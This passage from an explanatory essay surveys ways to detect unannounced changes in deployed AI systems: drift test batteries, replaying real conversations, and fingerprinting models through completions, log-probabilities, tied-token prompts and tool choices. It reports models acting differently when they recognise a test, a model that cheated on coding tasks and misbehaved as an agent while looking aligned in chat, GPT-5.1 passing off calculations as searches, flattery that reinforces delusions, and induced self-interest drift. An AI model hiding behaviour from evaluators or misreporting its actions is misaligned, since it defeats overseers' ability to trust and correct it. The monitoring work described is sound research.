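The many alarms in the second row are probably due to dependence between the moving averages. Neighbouring averages share seven of their eight episodes, but the detector's threshold is set as if they were independent. The third row is the researchers' own method. It seems to be the only usable one, although three runs are too few to estimate its delay precisely. In another test, the researchers changed the landmarks' colours, which forced the agents to rework their message code, but average reward hardly changed.

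### Scoring actions instead of rewards

A detector for falling reward will miss a successful reward hack, such as the digit-string trick described earlier, because every high reward pushes W back towards zero. The operator could also set an alarm for rising reward, but successful training would trigger it too.

Some tests that sound suitable do not detect a change in the system's own strategy. *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2022) presents a CUSUM-type test for whether the *best* policy has changed. One application was an app that sends medical interns tips to get them moving. The tips may stop working once the interns are used to them. The test is designed to allow the policy that generated the data to vary over time, so an app that kept changing its own strategy would not set it off.

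To catch a change of strategy, the detector should score what the system does. Mridul, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs*, describe a way to notice that another agent has stopped following a known policy π, using only the situations it faced and the actions it took. When the agent takes action a in situation s, the observed error is 1 − π(a | s), so an unlikely action counts as a large error. Even an agent that follows π faithfully makes errors by this measure, because π is probabilistic. Its expected error is

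e_f = Σₐ π(a | s)(1 − π(a | s))

The method therefore subtracts an allowance at each step:

d = α e_f + (1 − α)(n − 1)/n

The second term is the expected error of an agent that picks among n actions at random, which stands in for an unknown new policy. The *running error* goes up by the observed error and down by the allowance d, but can't fall below zero. When it reaches a threshold, the method flags a switch. Raising α, a setting between 0 and 1, makes the allowance smaller, so the running error climbs faster after a switch, but ordinary randomness is also more likely to cause a false alarm.

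The resemblance to CUSUM is close, but the running error adds up probabilities instead of log-likelihood ratios, so it lacks the e^h guarantee. It also has a blind spot, which shows up if one applies the formulas to the invented assistant. Suppose π edits 70% of the time and asks a question otherwise, and α is 0.9, which makes the allowance 0.428:

| Actual editing rate | Average observed error | Average change in running error |
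|---|---|---|
| 70% (still following π) | 0.42 | −0.008 |
| 60% | 0.46 | +0.032 |
| 90% | 0.34 | −0.088 |

The method would catch an assistant that edits less often but miss one that has almost stopped asking questions. The second assistant would even seem to follow π more closely than π itself does, because it nearly always takes the likeliest action under π. An operator worried about changes in both directions could run two CUSUMs, one tuned to a fall and one to a rise.

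The running error has an important advantage over a plain rate because its allowance depends on the situation. If riskier requests come in and π would ask more questions about them, the expected error adjusts. As long as the agent still follows π, the running error never rises on average, whatever the mix of requests.

Mridul and colleagues tested the method in a simulated hunt on a 10 × 10 grid. Predator B switched between chasing one prey and the other every 100 steps, and predator A had to infer the current target from B's movements. The running error for the wrong policy rose quickly after each switch. Predator A's average reward per episode was 90.0, compared with 60.1 for a predator trained without the detector. The higher reward shows that the detections were useful, but Mridul and colleagues give no false-alarm rate. B also had only two policies, and A knew both in advance.

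Like predator A, the operator of a deployed system has a known policy to compare against, which is the reference version. Running the reference version on logged situations gives the probability that it would have taken each action the current version took. For a language model, the operator first has to sort free text into types of action, such as editing or asking. These probabilities are enough to detect that the system has left its old policy. The method identifies the new policy by picking the best match from a bank of known policies, but a strategy that nobody chose is unlikely to be in the bank.

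### Dating a change at German petrol stations

Outsiders can sometimes find a change point that companies have not disclosed. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied what happened to prices when German petrol stations adopted pricing software, which became widely available in 2017. Nobody published which stations had adopted it or when, but stations must report every price change to a public authority in real time, so the economists could look for the software's effects in the prices.

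The study that Clark and Ershov summarise in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023) tracked four markers at each fuel station: how many times a day it changed its price, how fast it responded to competitors, and how strongly its prices reacted to the cost of crude oil and to local weather. For each marker, the economists tested every week as a possible break. They used an F-statistic to measure how much better the data fitted a model with a break in that week than one without, and took the week with the highest F-statistic as the candidate date. They counted a station as an adopter if the candidate dates of at least two markers fell within four weeks of each other.

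About 20% of stations met this test. A single candidate date means little, because some week always has the highest F-statistic, even at a station where nothing happened. Most of the breaks fell in the summer of 2017, when the software's makers were advertising it. This is better evidence, because chance coincidences would have been scattered over the whole period.

Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits. The economists therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted it as a stand-in for a decision by the brand's headquarters, which shouldn't depend on conditions at any one station. They estimated that adoption raised margins by roughly 15%. Margins did not rise at stations with no local competitor. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted. Clark and Ershov put that rise at almost 40%,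 but Ershov gave a figure of 30% in a later webinar, MSI's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024).

The dates and the list of adopters are both inferences that depend on the choice of markers. An earlier version of the study, by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), used three markers, including the average size of price changes but not oil or weather, and classified about 30% of stations as adopters. Some stations must therefore have counted as adopters under only one set of markers. A new manager or competitor could also change two markers at once. Random mistakes of this kind would tend to obscure the software's estimated effect rather than create a false one, but they make the date for any single station unreliable.

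The choice of statistic can also determine which change gets dated. In the 2021 version, margins in two-station markets did not begin to rise until about a year after both stations had adopted. Over a similar period, each station became more likely to respond immediately to a rival's price cut with a cut of its own, while its response to price increases did not change. One explanation suggested in the paper is that the algorithms were learning that undercutting was unprofitable. If so, there were two changes. The first was the owners' decision to install the software, which quickly affected how often and how fast prices moved. The second was a change of strategy, which may have happened without anyone choosing it. A detector that watched only the number of daily price changes would have flagged the installation about a year earlier and missed the change of strategy.

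## Asking each version the same test questions

An operator can write a *test battery*, a fixed set of questions or tasks, and give it to the reference version and every later version, instead of watching live traffic. Customers and outside researchers can do this too, because it only requires sending the model questions.

Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou popularized the idea in 2023, when they compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and reported large changes on several tasks. GPT-4, for example, seemed to have become much worse at writing code that would run. Critics replied that some of this decline was only a change of format, because the June version put formatting marks around its code and the test submitted the answers without removing them. Chen, Zaharia and Zou also measured how often a version disagreed with itself when asked the same question again,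 and reported rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, builds a full method around that kind of check.

### From questions to a score

Kaplan starts with a *stem*, a question meant to reveal one tendency, such as whether a model would accept being shut down by its operator. A second model writes six paraphrases of each stem, so that the result doesn't depend on its exact wording. The paraphrases need checking, because rewriting a question can change its correct answer. *The Wording Effect* (2026) describes a pipeline that checks rewritten questions before any tested model sees them.

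The three batteries consist of 30 stems on self-interest, which test whether the model declines resources, access or autonomy that its task doesn't need; 30 stems on accepting human oversight; and 35 harmful requests from a public benchmark, without paraphrases. A separate language model, the scorer, sorts each reply into a category. On self-interest, the model can seek the extra resource, hedge or decline, and only declining counts as aligned. Drift is the difference between two versions' shares of aligned answers, in percentage points. Kaplan compares the versions question by question, so differences in difficulty between questions don't affect the result.

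These batteries measure general tendencies. To catch a change of strategy, an operator would want questions that the system would answer differently under the old strategy than under the new one. For the coding assistant that switched from asking about ambiguous requests to asking about risky ones, those would be requests that are ambiguous but safe, or clear but risky.

Kaplan argues that the scorer doesn't have to be more capable than the model it scores, because its mistakes cancel out if it makes the same ones before and after the change. I think this is mostly right, but it failed in the 2023 study, where the test was the same in March and June but only the June answers caused errors. Kaplan's own scorer had a similar weakness, because it assigned a category even to replies based on a misreading of the question. When he excluded those replies, three marginal results disappeared and the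 main ones remained.

To test whether the batteries detect drift, Kaplan produced it himself. He fine-tuned (further trained) two open models on 6,000 medical questions and answers. In successive versions, he replaced a growing share of the correct answers with subtly harmful ones, from none to all. The models were Qwen3.5-9B, which can answer with or without reasoning in writing first, and Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning phase.

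He used the model trained only on correct advice as his reference because any fine-tuning can change a model. Training on correct advice alone lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests by 19 points in Llama and by 31 points in Qwen with its reasoning off. If he had used the original models as the reference, he would have attributed some of that drop to the harmful advice.

### How small a change the test can detect

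The *null test* compares a system with itself. Kaplan asked each of 40 set-ups every question twice, where a set-up is a model with a particular fine-tuning and reasoning setting. On self-interest, the two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 points, but the differences went in both directions and averaged 0.6 points. The difference was statistically significant in 2 of the 40 cases, as expected from a test with a 5% false-alarm rate.

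From the same noise one can work out the *minimum detectable drift*, the smallest true change that the test would catch 80% of the time:

minimum detectable drift = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE ≈ 2.8 × SE, where SE = s/√n

SE is the standard error of the measured drift, n is the number of stems, and s is how much the measured drift varies from stem to stem. The test detects a change when the measured drift is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true drift were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the test would detect it only half the time. It detects a true drift 0.84 standard errors larger 80% of the time. To raise that to 90%, an operator has to accept a minimum detectable drift about 16% larger or write more questions.

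Halving the minimum detectable drift takes four times as many stems, because n is under a square root. A 30-stem battery that can detect 8 points would need 120 stems to detect 4 and 480 to detect 2. Extra paraphrases help less than extra stems, since a model tends to answer all the paraphrases of a question alike. In Kaplan's data, this similarity multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. A better scorer wouldn't help much either, because the scorer accounted for only 2 to 16% of the variability, and most of the rest came from the models' own randomness.

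These are the minimum detectable drifts, in percentage points, for some representative comparisons:

| Model | Typical share of aligned self-interest answers | Self-interest | Oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 95% | 3.2 | 5.7 | 14.7 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | 85% | 8.0 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Llama | 63% | 10.8 | 11.3 | 19.6 |

The test is most precise for Qwen with reasoning on because nearly all its answers are the same. To detect a 5-point drift in self-interest on Llama, Kaplan would need about 140 stems (30 × (10.8/5)²).

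When Kaplan finds no significant change, he reports how large a change he could have missed. His bound is the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval. For Qwen trained on 75% harmful advice, with reasoning on, the interval for self-interest ran from −2.9 to +0.9, so any drift was probably under 3 points. For Qwen trained on 25% harmful advice, with reasoning off, it ran from −9.2 to +0.3. That result also counts as "no significant change", but it is compatible with a fall of 9 points.

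Many published rates of misbehaviour are too low for tests of this size to detect a change reliably. Telling a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each version. Averaging over many tendencies can also hide a change. In a preliminary run with seven tendencies, the overall score of a Qwen model trained only on harmful advice fell by 2.6 points, well within the noise, while its self-interest score fell by about 18. Because Kaplan had picked self-interest for its large effect, he then wrote new questions to test it again, and the score fell by 12 points.

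### A shift that reasoning kept out of the answers

With reasoning on, Qwen seemed to shrug off the harmful advice until it made up nearly all of the training data. With reasoning off, the same weights gave very different answers:

| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest drift, Qwen with reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
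| Self-interest drift, Qwen with reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Self-interest drift, Llama | not tested | not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |
| Internal power-seeking reading, Qwen (share of its full shift) | 20% | 49% | 71% | 94% | 100% |

The last row shows the model's activations measured along a direction that tracks a trait. This measurement rises steadily with the harmful share, and at 75% it has completed the same fraction of its full shift as the reasoning-off answers have of theirs. The medical answers follow the same pattern. At a 75% harmful share, Qwen gave harmful answers to 42% of new medical questions with reasoning off and to 2% with reasoning on.

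The size of the hidden shift is less certain than its existence. Kaplan tested the 75% model without reasoning again in two later experiments and measured drifts of 21 and 23 points instead of 30.

Letting the model reason for 256 tokens, usually too few for it to finish, hid most of the drift at 75%, which fell from 21 points to 5. Filler of the same length, such as a row of dots, seemed to hide some of the drift too, though the evidence for that is weaker. The model doesn't appear to have been concealing bad intentions, because its reasoning was aligned about as often as its answers, and misaligned reasoning led to an aligned answer in only 6 of 349 replies.

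Kaplan offers two main explanations. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have changed how the model answers directly more than how it answers after reasoning. Or reasoning may let the original safety training take effect again. He could test the first explanation by fine-tuning on examples that include reasoning, but hasn't done so. Reasoning also pushes every version towards 100% aligned, which leaves little room for differences. This ceiling explains part of the effect, but it can't account for 20 or 30 points.

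An operator should therefore run the battery under every reasoning setting available to users. Companies adjust this setting after release, as Anthropic did when it lowered Claude Code's default in March 2026. In a model like the 75% Qwen, shortening the reasoning budget would expose little of the shift, but turning reasoning off would expose all of it, even with the weights unchanged.

It is unclear how far these results carry over to commercial systems. Both models are small, and Kaplan induced the drift with a concentrated dose of bad examples, whereas a quiet change in a deployed system would more likely come from a flawed reward or a provider's update. He wrote the battery himself and decided which answers count as aligned. For most doses, he did a single training run. I put a fair amount of weight on the comparison between reasoning on and off, because the effect is large and the medical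 questions and internal readings support it. I put much less weight on the 90% threshold.

The questions were also all in chat format, which may matter a lot. In 2025 work that Kaplan discusses, MacDiarmid and colleagues took a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and gave it further safety training on chat prompts. The model then looked aligned in chat tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

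### One model name, two months apart

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) reports a large change in a deployed model. In OpenAI's API, the name gpt-5-chat-latest pointed to whichever version of GPT-5 ChatGPT was using at the time. In August 2025, the SpiralBench benchmark ran 20-turn conversations with this model, in which another model played a trusting user who, for example, was drawn to conspiracy theories or showed early signs of mania. In early October, Kirgis and colleagues repeated 14 of these conversations from the same opening messages.

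GPT-5 graded every reply for four harmful behaviours, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, and four helpful ones, such as pushing back and suggesting outside help. In August the harmful behaviours outweighed the helpful ones by about ten to one, and in October the ratio was roughly reversed.

Kirgis and colleagues had no null test, but GPT-4o served as something close to a control. They tested it in the same way and it scored about the same in both months, so a change in the simulated user or the grader is unlikely to explain the reversal. The exact size of the reversal is less certain, because human graders also scored the October conversations and put the helpful behaviours ahead by only about 2.6 to one. Two tests also can't show when in those two months the model changed, or whether it changed more than once.

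This change was an improvement, but a customer who had relied on the August results would have been just as wrong about the model in October. Results also varied with how the model was accessed. In October, GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the ChatGPT app, while GPT-5 behaved slightly better through the API. Testers should therefore use the same interface as the users whose experience they want to measure.

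### When the model recognises the test

The main objection to any set of test questions is that a model may recognise it as a test and behave differently. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that this can bias results either way. A model may behave well because it is being watched, or badly because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no real consequences.

A constant bias would barely affect a comparison between versions, but the comparison becomes misleading if one version recognises tests more often than another. Suppose a model gives aligned answers 95% of the time when it recognises a test and 80% of the time when it doesn't. If an update raises the share of questions it recognises from 20% to 60%, its score rises from 83% to 89%, even though it treats real users the same as before. The same increase could hide a real decline of six points.

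Two versions of a model can differ widely. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for OpenAI, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested for alignment in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a checkpoint of GPT-5.5. The newer model may recognise fewer tests, or it may only mention them less often.

The evidence on how much recognising a test affects a model's behaviour is mixed. OpenAI accepts that it has already influenced the results of some alignment tests. In one study reviewed in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), adding or removing a model's remarks about being tested had at most small effects on its answers. Another study reviewed there suggests that models can learn about tests in training and behave more safely as a result, without ever mentioning a test. If so, the number of such remarks is a poor measure of the size of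 the bias.

Two scoring models rated Kaplan's questions 6 out of 7 on average for how likely they were to come from a test. He found no sign that this resemblance to tests drove his results, since the self-interest stems that looked most like tests drifted no more than the others. But he had no real users' questions for comparison, and he says his check doesn't cover a model that hides a change on purpose.

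A test can still represent a model's behaviour in real use even if the model suspects it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that some tasks may look like tests wherever they occur. If a model meets the same mix of tasks in real use, it will be just as suspicious there. A developer can check this by comparing the two settings. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does so by counting the model's remarks about being tested. The rate was about the same in its safety tests as in live traffic, except in a test of attempts to break the model's safeguards.

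When the rates differ, *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* proposes rewriting the questions to look more like real use. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* instead adjusts the model's activations during the test, which requires access to its internals.

### Replaying real conversations

A developer with access to its own traffic can use real conversations instead of writing test questions. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI takes conversations between users and the current model, cuts each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and has the new model write the next reply, which avoids having to simulate the user. A grading model checks each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and OpenAI uses the share it flags to forecast the rate after release. The study covers about 1.3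 million conversations and four versions of GPT-5.

When asked to judge whether conversations were tests, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, about the same as the 5.4% of real conversations. It classified at least 98.9% of the conversations in each group of traditional tests as tests. It seemed to rely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions.

Among types of forbidden content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts got the direction of the change right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. OpenAI reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

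But a much simpler forecast did about as well overall. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues compared replay with the assumption that every rate would stay where it had been under GPT-5.2. Replay was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but an operator doesn't know in advance which categories those will be.

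OpenAI first tried the method in a release with GPT-5.4. Before launch, the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimated that 99.9534% of replies would comply with OpenAI's harassment policy, or about 47 violations per 100,000 replies. Williams and colleagues later measured 63 per 100,000 in live use. Assuming that the rate would stay at GPT-5.2's 56 would have given a closer estimate.

Replay's worst forecast was for calculator hacking, GPT-5.1's habit of passing off calculations as searches. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. The rate under GPT-5.2 had been 11, so replay predicted a fall when the rate actually tripled. However, the researchers found that a replay before GPT-5.1's release would have revealed the habit.

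To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. The replayed rates should have matched the live ones, but in the categories with the largest errors they often didn't, so most of the error came from how the replay imitated the live service and its tools. If the imitation had been perfect, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. An operator can cancel part of this mismatch by replaying the same conversations through both the reference version and the current one, but that won't help if a new strategy depends on a tool the replay lacks.

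Agents are harder to replay because their tools read and change files, websites and databases. For coding agents, OpenAI has another model imitate the tools' responses. A GPT-5.4 judge was asked to tell the real run from the simulated one. It chose the simulated run 49.5% of the time, about as often as by guessing, when the imitating model also had the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network access. When the imitating model lacked these resources, the judge chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time.

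Williams and colleagues also found that misbehaviour rates vary considerably between releases. For the typical category, the rate varied even more within the life of one model than from one model to the next. Changes to the system prompt and in what users ask for may explain much of this variation, but it is still a reason to repeat the replay at intervals instead of only at launch.

Even frequent, faithful replays would miss some changes. The method can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than about one in 200,000 messages. It also examines one reply at a time, in a conversation whose earlier replies came from the old model, so it could miss a new model that gradually misleads users over 20 turns. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments and saw no meaningful improvement. Outsiders can't access recent traffic, but they can replay WildChat, a public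 collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's own data.

The list of misbehaviours is another limitation. It includes asking for unnecessary confirmation, which resembles Composer's habit of asking questions, but only because OpenAI had already seen this in GPT-5.1. To find habits that aren't on the list, OpenAI runs an automated audit of the replayed conversations. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a search that also guards against false discoveries. Both versions answer the same prompts, and a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and proposes a difference in plain words, such as that one version asks more questions. A statistical test then checks the proposal on pairs that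 the language model hasn't seen, with a correction for the number of proposals. The new pairs are essential because a reader will find some difference in any 20 pairs of answers, even if the same model wrote them all.

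## Policy fingerprints

A policy fingerprint is a short vector that records what a system does on a few chosen inputs. An operator compares two versions of the system by measuring the distance between their vectors. Unlike a test battery, this does not require anyone to decide which answers count as good. Some fingerprints require little enough computation to take every hour and are sensitive enough to detect a single step of retraining. Interpreting a difference between two fingerprints is much harder than detecting one.

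### A few states that describe a policy

The method comes from reinforcement learning, where researchers wanted to predict a policy's return (the total reward it earns in an episode) without running it. Harb, Schaul and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Evaluation Networks*, trained a second network to make the prediction and compared two ways of describing the policy to it. One was to list all the policy's weights, which worked for single-layer policies and failed for deeper ones. The other was to show the policy K input states and list its responses:

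f(π) = [π(s₁), π(s₂), …, π(s_K)]

The states start as random noise. Training adjusts them together with the second network, so they become situations in which a policy's choice of action helps predict its return. On Cart Pole, a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, 20 states with two possible actions each gave a vector of 40 numbers, which was enough to guide a multi-layer policy to the best possible return.

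Faccio, Ramesh and colleagues (2022), in *General Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, found that copying a policy's actions in a handful of states can be enough to nearly match its performance. In Swimmer, a simulated worm that moves forward by bending its joints, they recorded a near-optimal policy's actions in three learned states and trained a new network to reproduce only those actions. The new network earned a return of 355, compared with 364 for the original. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, five states gave a return of 2,200, compared with 2,450. The three Swimmer actions consist of six numbers in total, while the policies in the paper's main experiments had about 70,000 weights. In Walker, which has two legs, the method needed at least 50 states to reach a return above 2,000.

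An operator would learn much less from comparing weights directly. Almost any training step changes the weights, and the size of the change is a poor guide to its effect on behaviour. Two networks can also have different weights and behave identically, for example if one is a copy of the other with two internal units swapped along with their connections. Fingerprints also work across architectures. Faccio and colleagues trained their evaluator on deep networks and then used it to find a linear policy that scored 345, close to the best deep network's 360. Customers can also record what a model does without access to its weights.

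These states were chosen because they help to predict return, which is a drawback for detecting a quiet change. If a system switches to a strategy that earns the same reward, its choices may differ only in other states.

### Comparing whole completions

Much of the work on language models started from a customer's suspicion that a provider was serving something cheaper than advertised. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed the test that later methods use as a baseline. The auditor takes 25 snippets of Wikipedia text in five languages and asks the model to continue each one ten times, for up to 50 tokens. The auditor then does the same with the reference version. For two completions y and y′ of the same snippet, the similarity k(y, y′) is the number of positions at which they have the same token. Completions of different snippets get a similarity of zero. The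 test statistic is the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD):

MMD = E[k(y, y′)] within the reference sample + E[k(y, y′)] within the new sample − 2 E[k(y, y′)] between the two samples

E stands for the average over pairs. If both samples come from the same model, completions resemble those in the other sample as much as those in their own, and the MMD is close to zero. To find out how large the MMD gets by chance, the auditor draws many pairs of samples from the reference version alone. A new sample fails at the 5% level if its MMD exceeds 95% of the values from those pairs.

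In simulations, the test detected watermarking (a hidden statistical pattern added to the text) and quantization (storing the weights at lower precision to save money) with a median power of 77.4%. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints, each a provider's service for one of four Llama models, and 11 failed. They set the false-alarm rate at 1% and failed an endpoint only if it differed from Meta's published weights at both full and half precision, so chance should account for fewer than one of the failures. One provider's Llama was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

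The test also detected a Llama model that the researchers had fine-tuned on computer code, even though the test prompts were Wikipedia snippets. After 42 training steps, it detected the change more than half the time. Because retraining on one subject shows up in others, an operator can detect a change without knowing where to look, but can't tell from the alarm which subject the model was retrained on.

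### One letter in, one token out

A completion is a single random draw from the model's probabilities, so an auditor needs many of them. Some APIs also return *log-probabilities*, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the likeliest next tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the letter "x", request one token of output, and record the log-probabilities of the top candidates, usually between 5 and 20 of them. After repeating this for both versions, they compute

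S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

where āᵢ is the average log-probability of token i under the reference version, b̄ᵢ is the same average under the current one, and n is the number of tokens seen. The averages are necessary because even an unchanged model returns slightly different values each time, depending on which other requests the server is processing and on which chips. To decide whether S is too large to be chance, the researchers pool the two samples, split the pool at random many times, and count how often a random split gives an S at least as large.

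The test used 290 altered copies of five small open models. Some copies had been fine-tuned on between 1 and 512 ordinary conversations, and others had some weights removed or noise added to their weights. In the table, accuracy is the chance that a method gives an altered copy a higher score than an unaltered one, so guessing would score 0.5. Cost is for a year of hourly sampling at GPT-4.1 prices.

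| Method | Accuracy | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Whole completions (Model Equality Testing) | 0.67 | $146 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.92 | $0.14 |

Log-probability tracking could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning on one conversation. All three methods struggled with LoRA, which saves resources by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights unchanged. In one model, a single LoRA step changed the effective weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step.

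The $0.14 pays for one request an hour, so a sample of 24 requests takes a day to collect. On live services, Chauvin and colleagues compared each run of 24 hourly requests with the 24 before it. They flagged a change if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They watched 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They asked four providers about changes they had suspected earlier, and none confirmed one. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, although one of those said it makes changes regularly. The false-alarm rate on live services is therefore unknown.

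This rule suits a service meant to stay the same. With Composer, a 24-hour window would mix about five versions. Comparing each version with the reference separately would avoid this mixing, but a test that can detect one training step would then probably raise an alarm at every release. For a system in continual training, the size of S over time would be more informative than the alarm.

Access is the other restriction. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for model APIs, only 23% of the endpoints that responded returned log-probabilities.

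### Prompts on which two tokens tie

Some of the same researchers found a way to get most of this sensitivity from output text alone. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, use *border inputs*, prompts on which two or more tokens tie for first place. A language model gives each possible token a score, and a setting called temperature, τ, controls how strongly it favours the highest. If the two leading tokens' scores differ by δ and the rest are far behind, the first token's probability is

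p = 1 / (1 + e^(−δ/τ))

At an exact tie δ is zero, and each token appears half the time at any temperature. Suppose an update then raises the first token's score by just 0.01:

| Temperature | First token before the update | First token after the update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50.2% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 73.1% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 99.995% |

Near the tie, p changes at a rate of 1/(4τ) per unit of δ, which grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero. The random noise stays the same, because a 50:50 choice has the same variance at every temperature, so the signal-to-noise ratio also grows without limit. On an ordinary prompt, lowering the temperature instead hides small updates, because the model gives the leading token every time and the output doesn't change. Chauvin and colleagues prove this result for any number of tied tokens and almost any direction of change in the weights.

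Arithmetic rounding and server noise produce many ties, although exact ties should almost never happen in theory. The researchers look for them by sending short random prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping as border inputs those that get more than one answer. They found at least one border input on about three quarters of 131 commercial endpoints.

The simplest decision rule is to raise an alarm if a token appears in one version's answers and never in the other's. This is unreliable with few samples. If a prompt has two equally likely answers, three samples are all the same a quarter of the time (2 × (1/2)³), and each such run would be a false alarm. In practice, the method uses five prompts with three new answers each, compares them with 50 stored answers per prompt, and averages the differences. It reached an accuracy of 0.90 and cost $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The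 best alternative that also needs only text, a version of Model Equality Testing run at temperature zero, reached 0.88 and cost $67 a year.

They also checked 53 live endpoints once a day for 23 days. An endpoint counted as changed if its average difference stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more, so a change took at least four days to confirm. Eight endpoints met this criterion. One provider, Together AI, confirmed one of the eight changes in its changelog. It had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model twice the size.

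A border input may work only once because the update it detects usually breaks the tie. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) points out that an auditor may have to search for new border inputs after each change, and proposes a fixed set of prompts for all endpoints instead. For a model that changes several times a day, the repeated searches could take more work than the checks.

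### Choosing among equivalent tools

*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) fingerprints an agent by its actions. In one test, the model must schedule a team meeting with one of four calendar tools that have identical descriptions but different names, such as "create_event" and "schedule_meeting". The researchers shuffle the order of the tools each time and record which one the model calls. They count failing to call a tool and making a malformed call as separate outcomes.

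Here is an invented example with three tools and ten runs of each version:

| Tool | Reference version | Current version | Difference in share | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| create_event | 7 | 2 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| schedule_meeting | 2 | 7 | +0.5 | 0.25 |
| add_event | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The fingerprints are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), and the squared distance between them is T = 0.5. (This is the maximum mean discrepancy again, with a similarity of 1 if two runs chose the same tool and 0 otherwise.)

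A permutation test shows whether a squared distance of 0.5 is more than chance. If the versions behave alike, it doesn't matter which version made which choice, so the operator pools all 20 choices and splits them into two groups of ten. Of the 184,756 possible splits, 6,844 (3.7%) give a squared distance of 0.5 or more. This is under 5%, so the operator concludes that the versions differ. If the current version had instead chosen create_event three times and schedule_meeting six times, T would be 0.32. About 10.6% of the splits reach that value, so the test would not detect a change, even though create_event's share had fallen by more than half.

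The real test uses 20 such situations with 50 runs of each, or 1,000 requests per endpoint, which typically costs less than a dollar. It adds up the distances across situations and estimates the chance level by randomly shuffling the choices within each situation 1,000 times. Wang and colleagues applied it to all 630 pairs of 36 open models and told every pair apart, with no false alarms when they compared each model with itself. With five runs per situation instead of 50, the test distinguished only 66% of the pairs.

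Model Equality Testing and RUT, another text-based test, also told all 630 pairs apart. RUT ranks a model's answers by how likely they are under the reference version. The advantage of tool choices appeared when the researchers added a system prompt without changing the weights. The table shows how many models each method wrongly reported as replaced.

| Added system prompt | AgentProv | Model Equality Testing | RUT |
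|---|---|---|---|
| A single space | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Customer-service instructions, about 50 tokens | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Safety policy | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Instructions from an agent framework | 2 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

The first three rows give the paper's headline false-alarm rates of 7%, 67% and 53%. The 7% is rough because it comes from one failure in 15 comparisons on five small models. Including the last two rows raises it to 3 in 27, or 11%. Two of those three failures came from the framework instructions, which are closest to how people deploy agents.

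The 630 pairs are also an easier test than the one an operator faces, because they pair separately released models, which probably differ far more than two consecutive versions of Composer. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) argues similarly that identification methods in general were designed to catch a provider that swaps one model for another, whereas a customer may need to know whether a model has drifted under the same name. AgentProv's results on small changes are mixed. It flagged neither of two models when the researchers stored their weights at 8-bit precision, and one of the two at 4-bit.

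### What a mismatch proves

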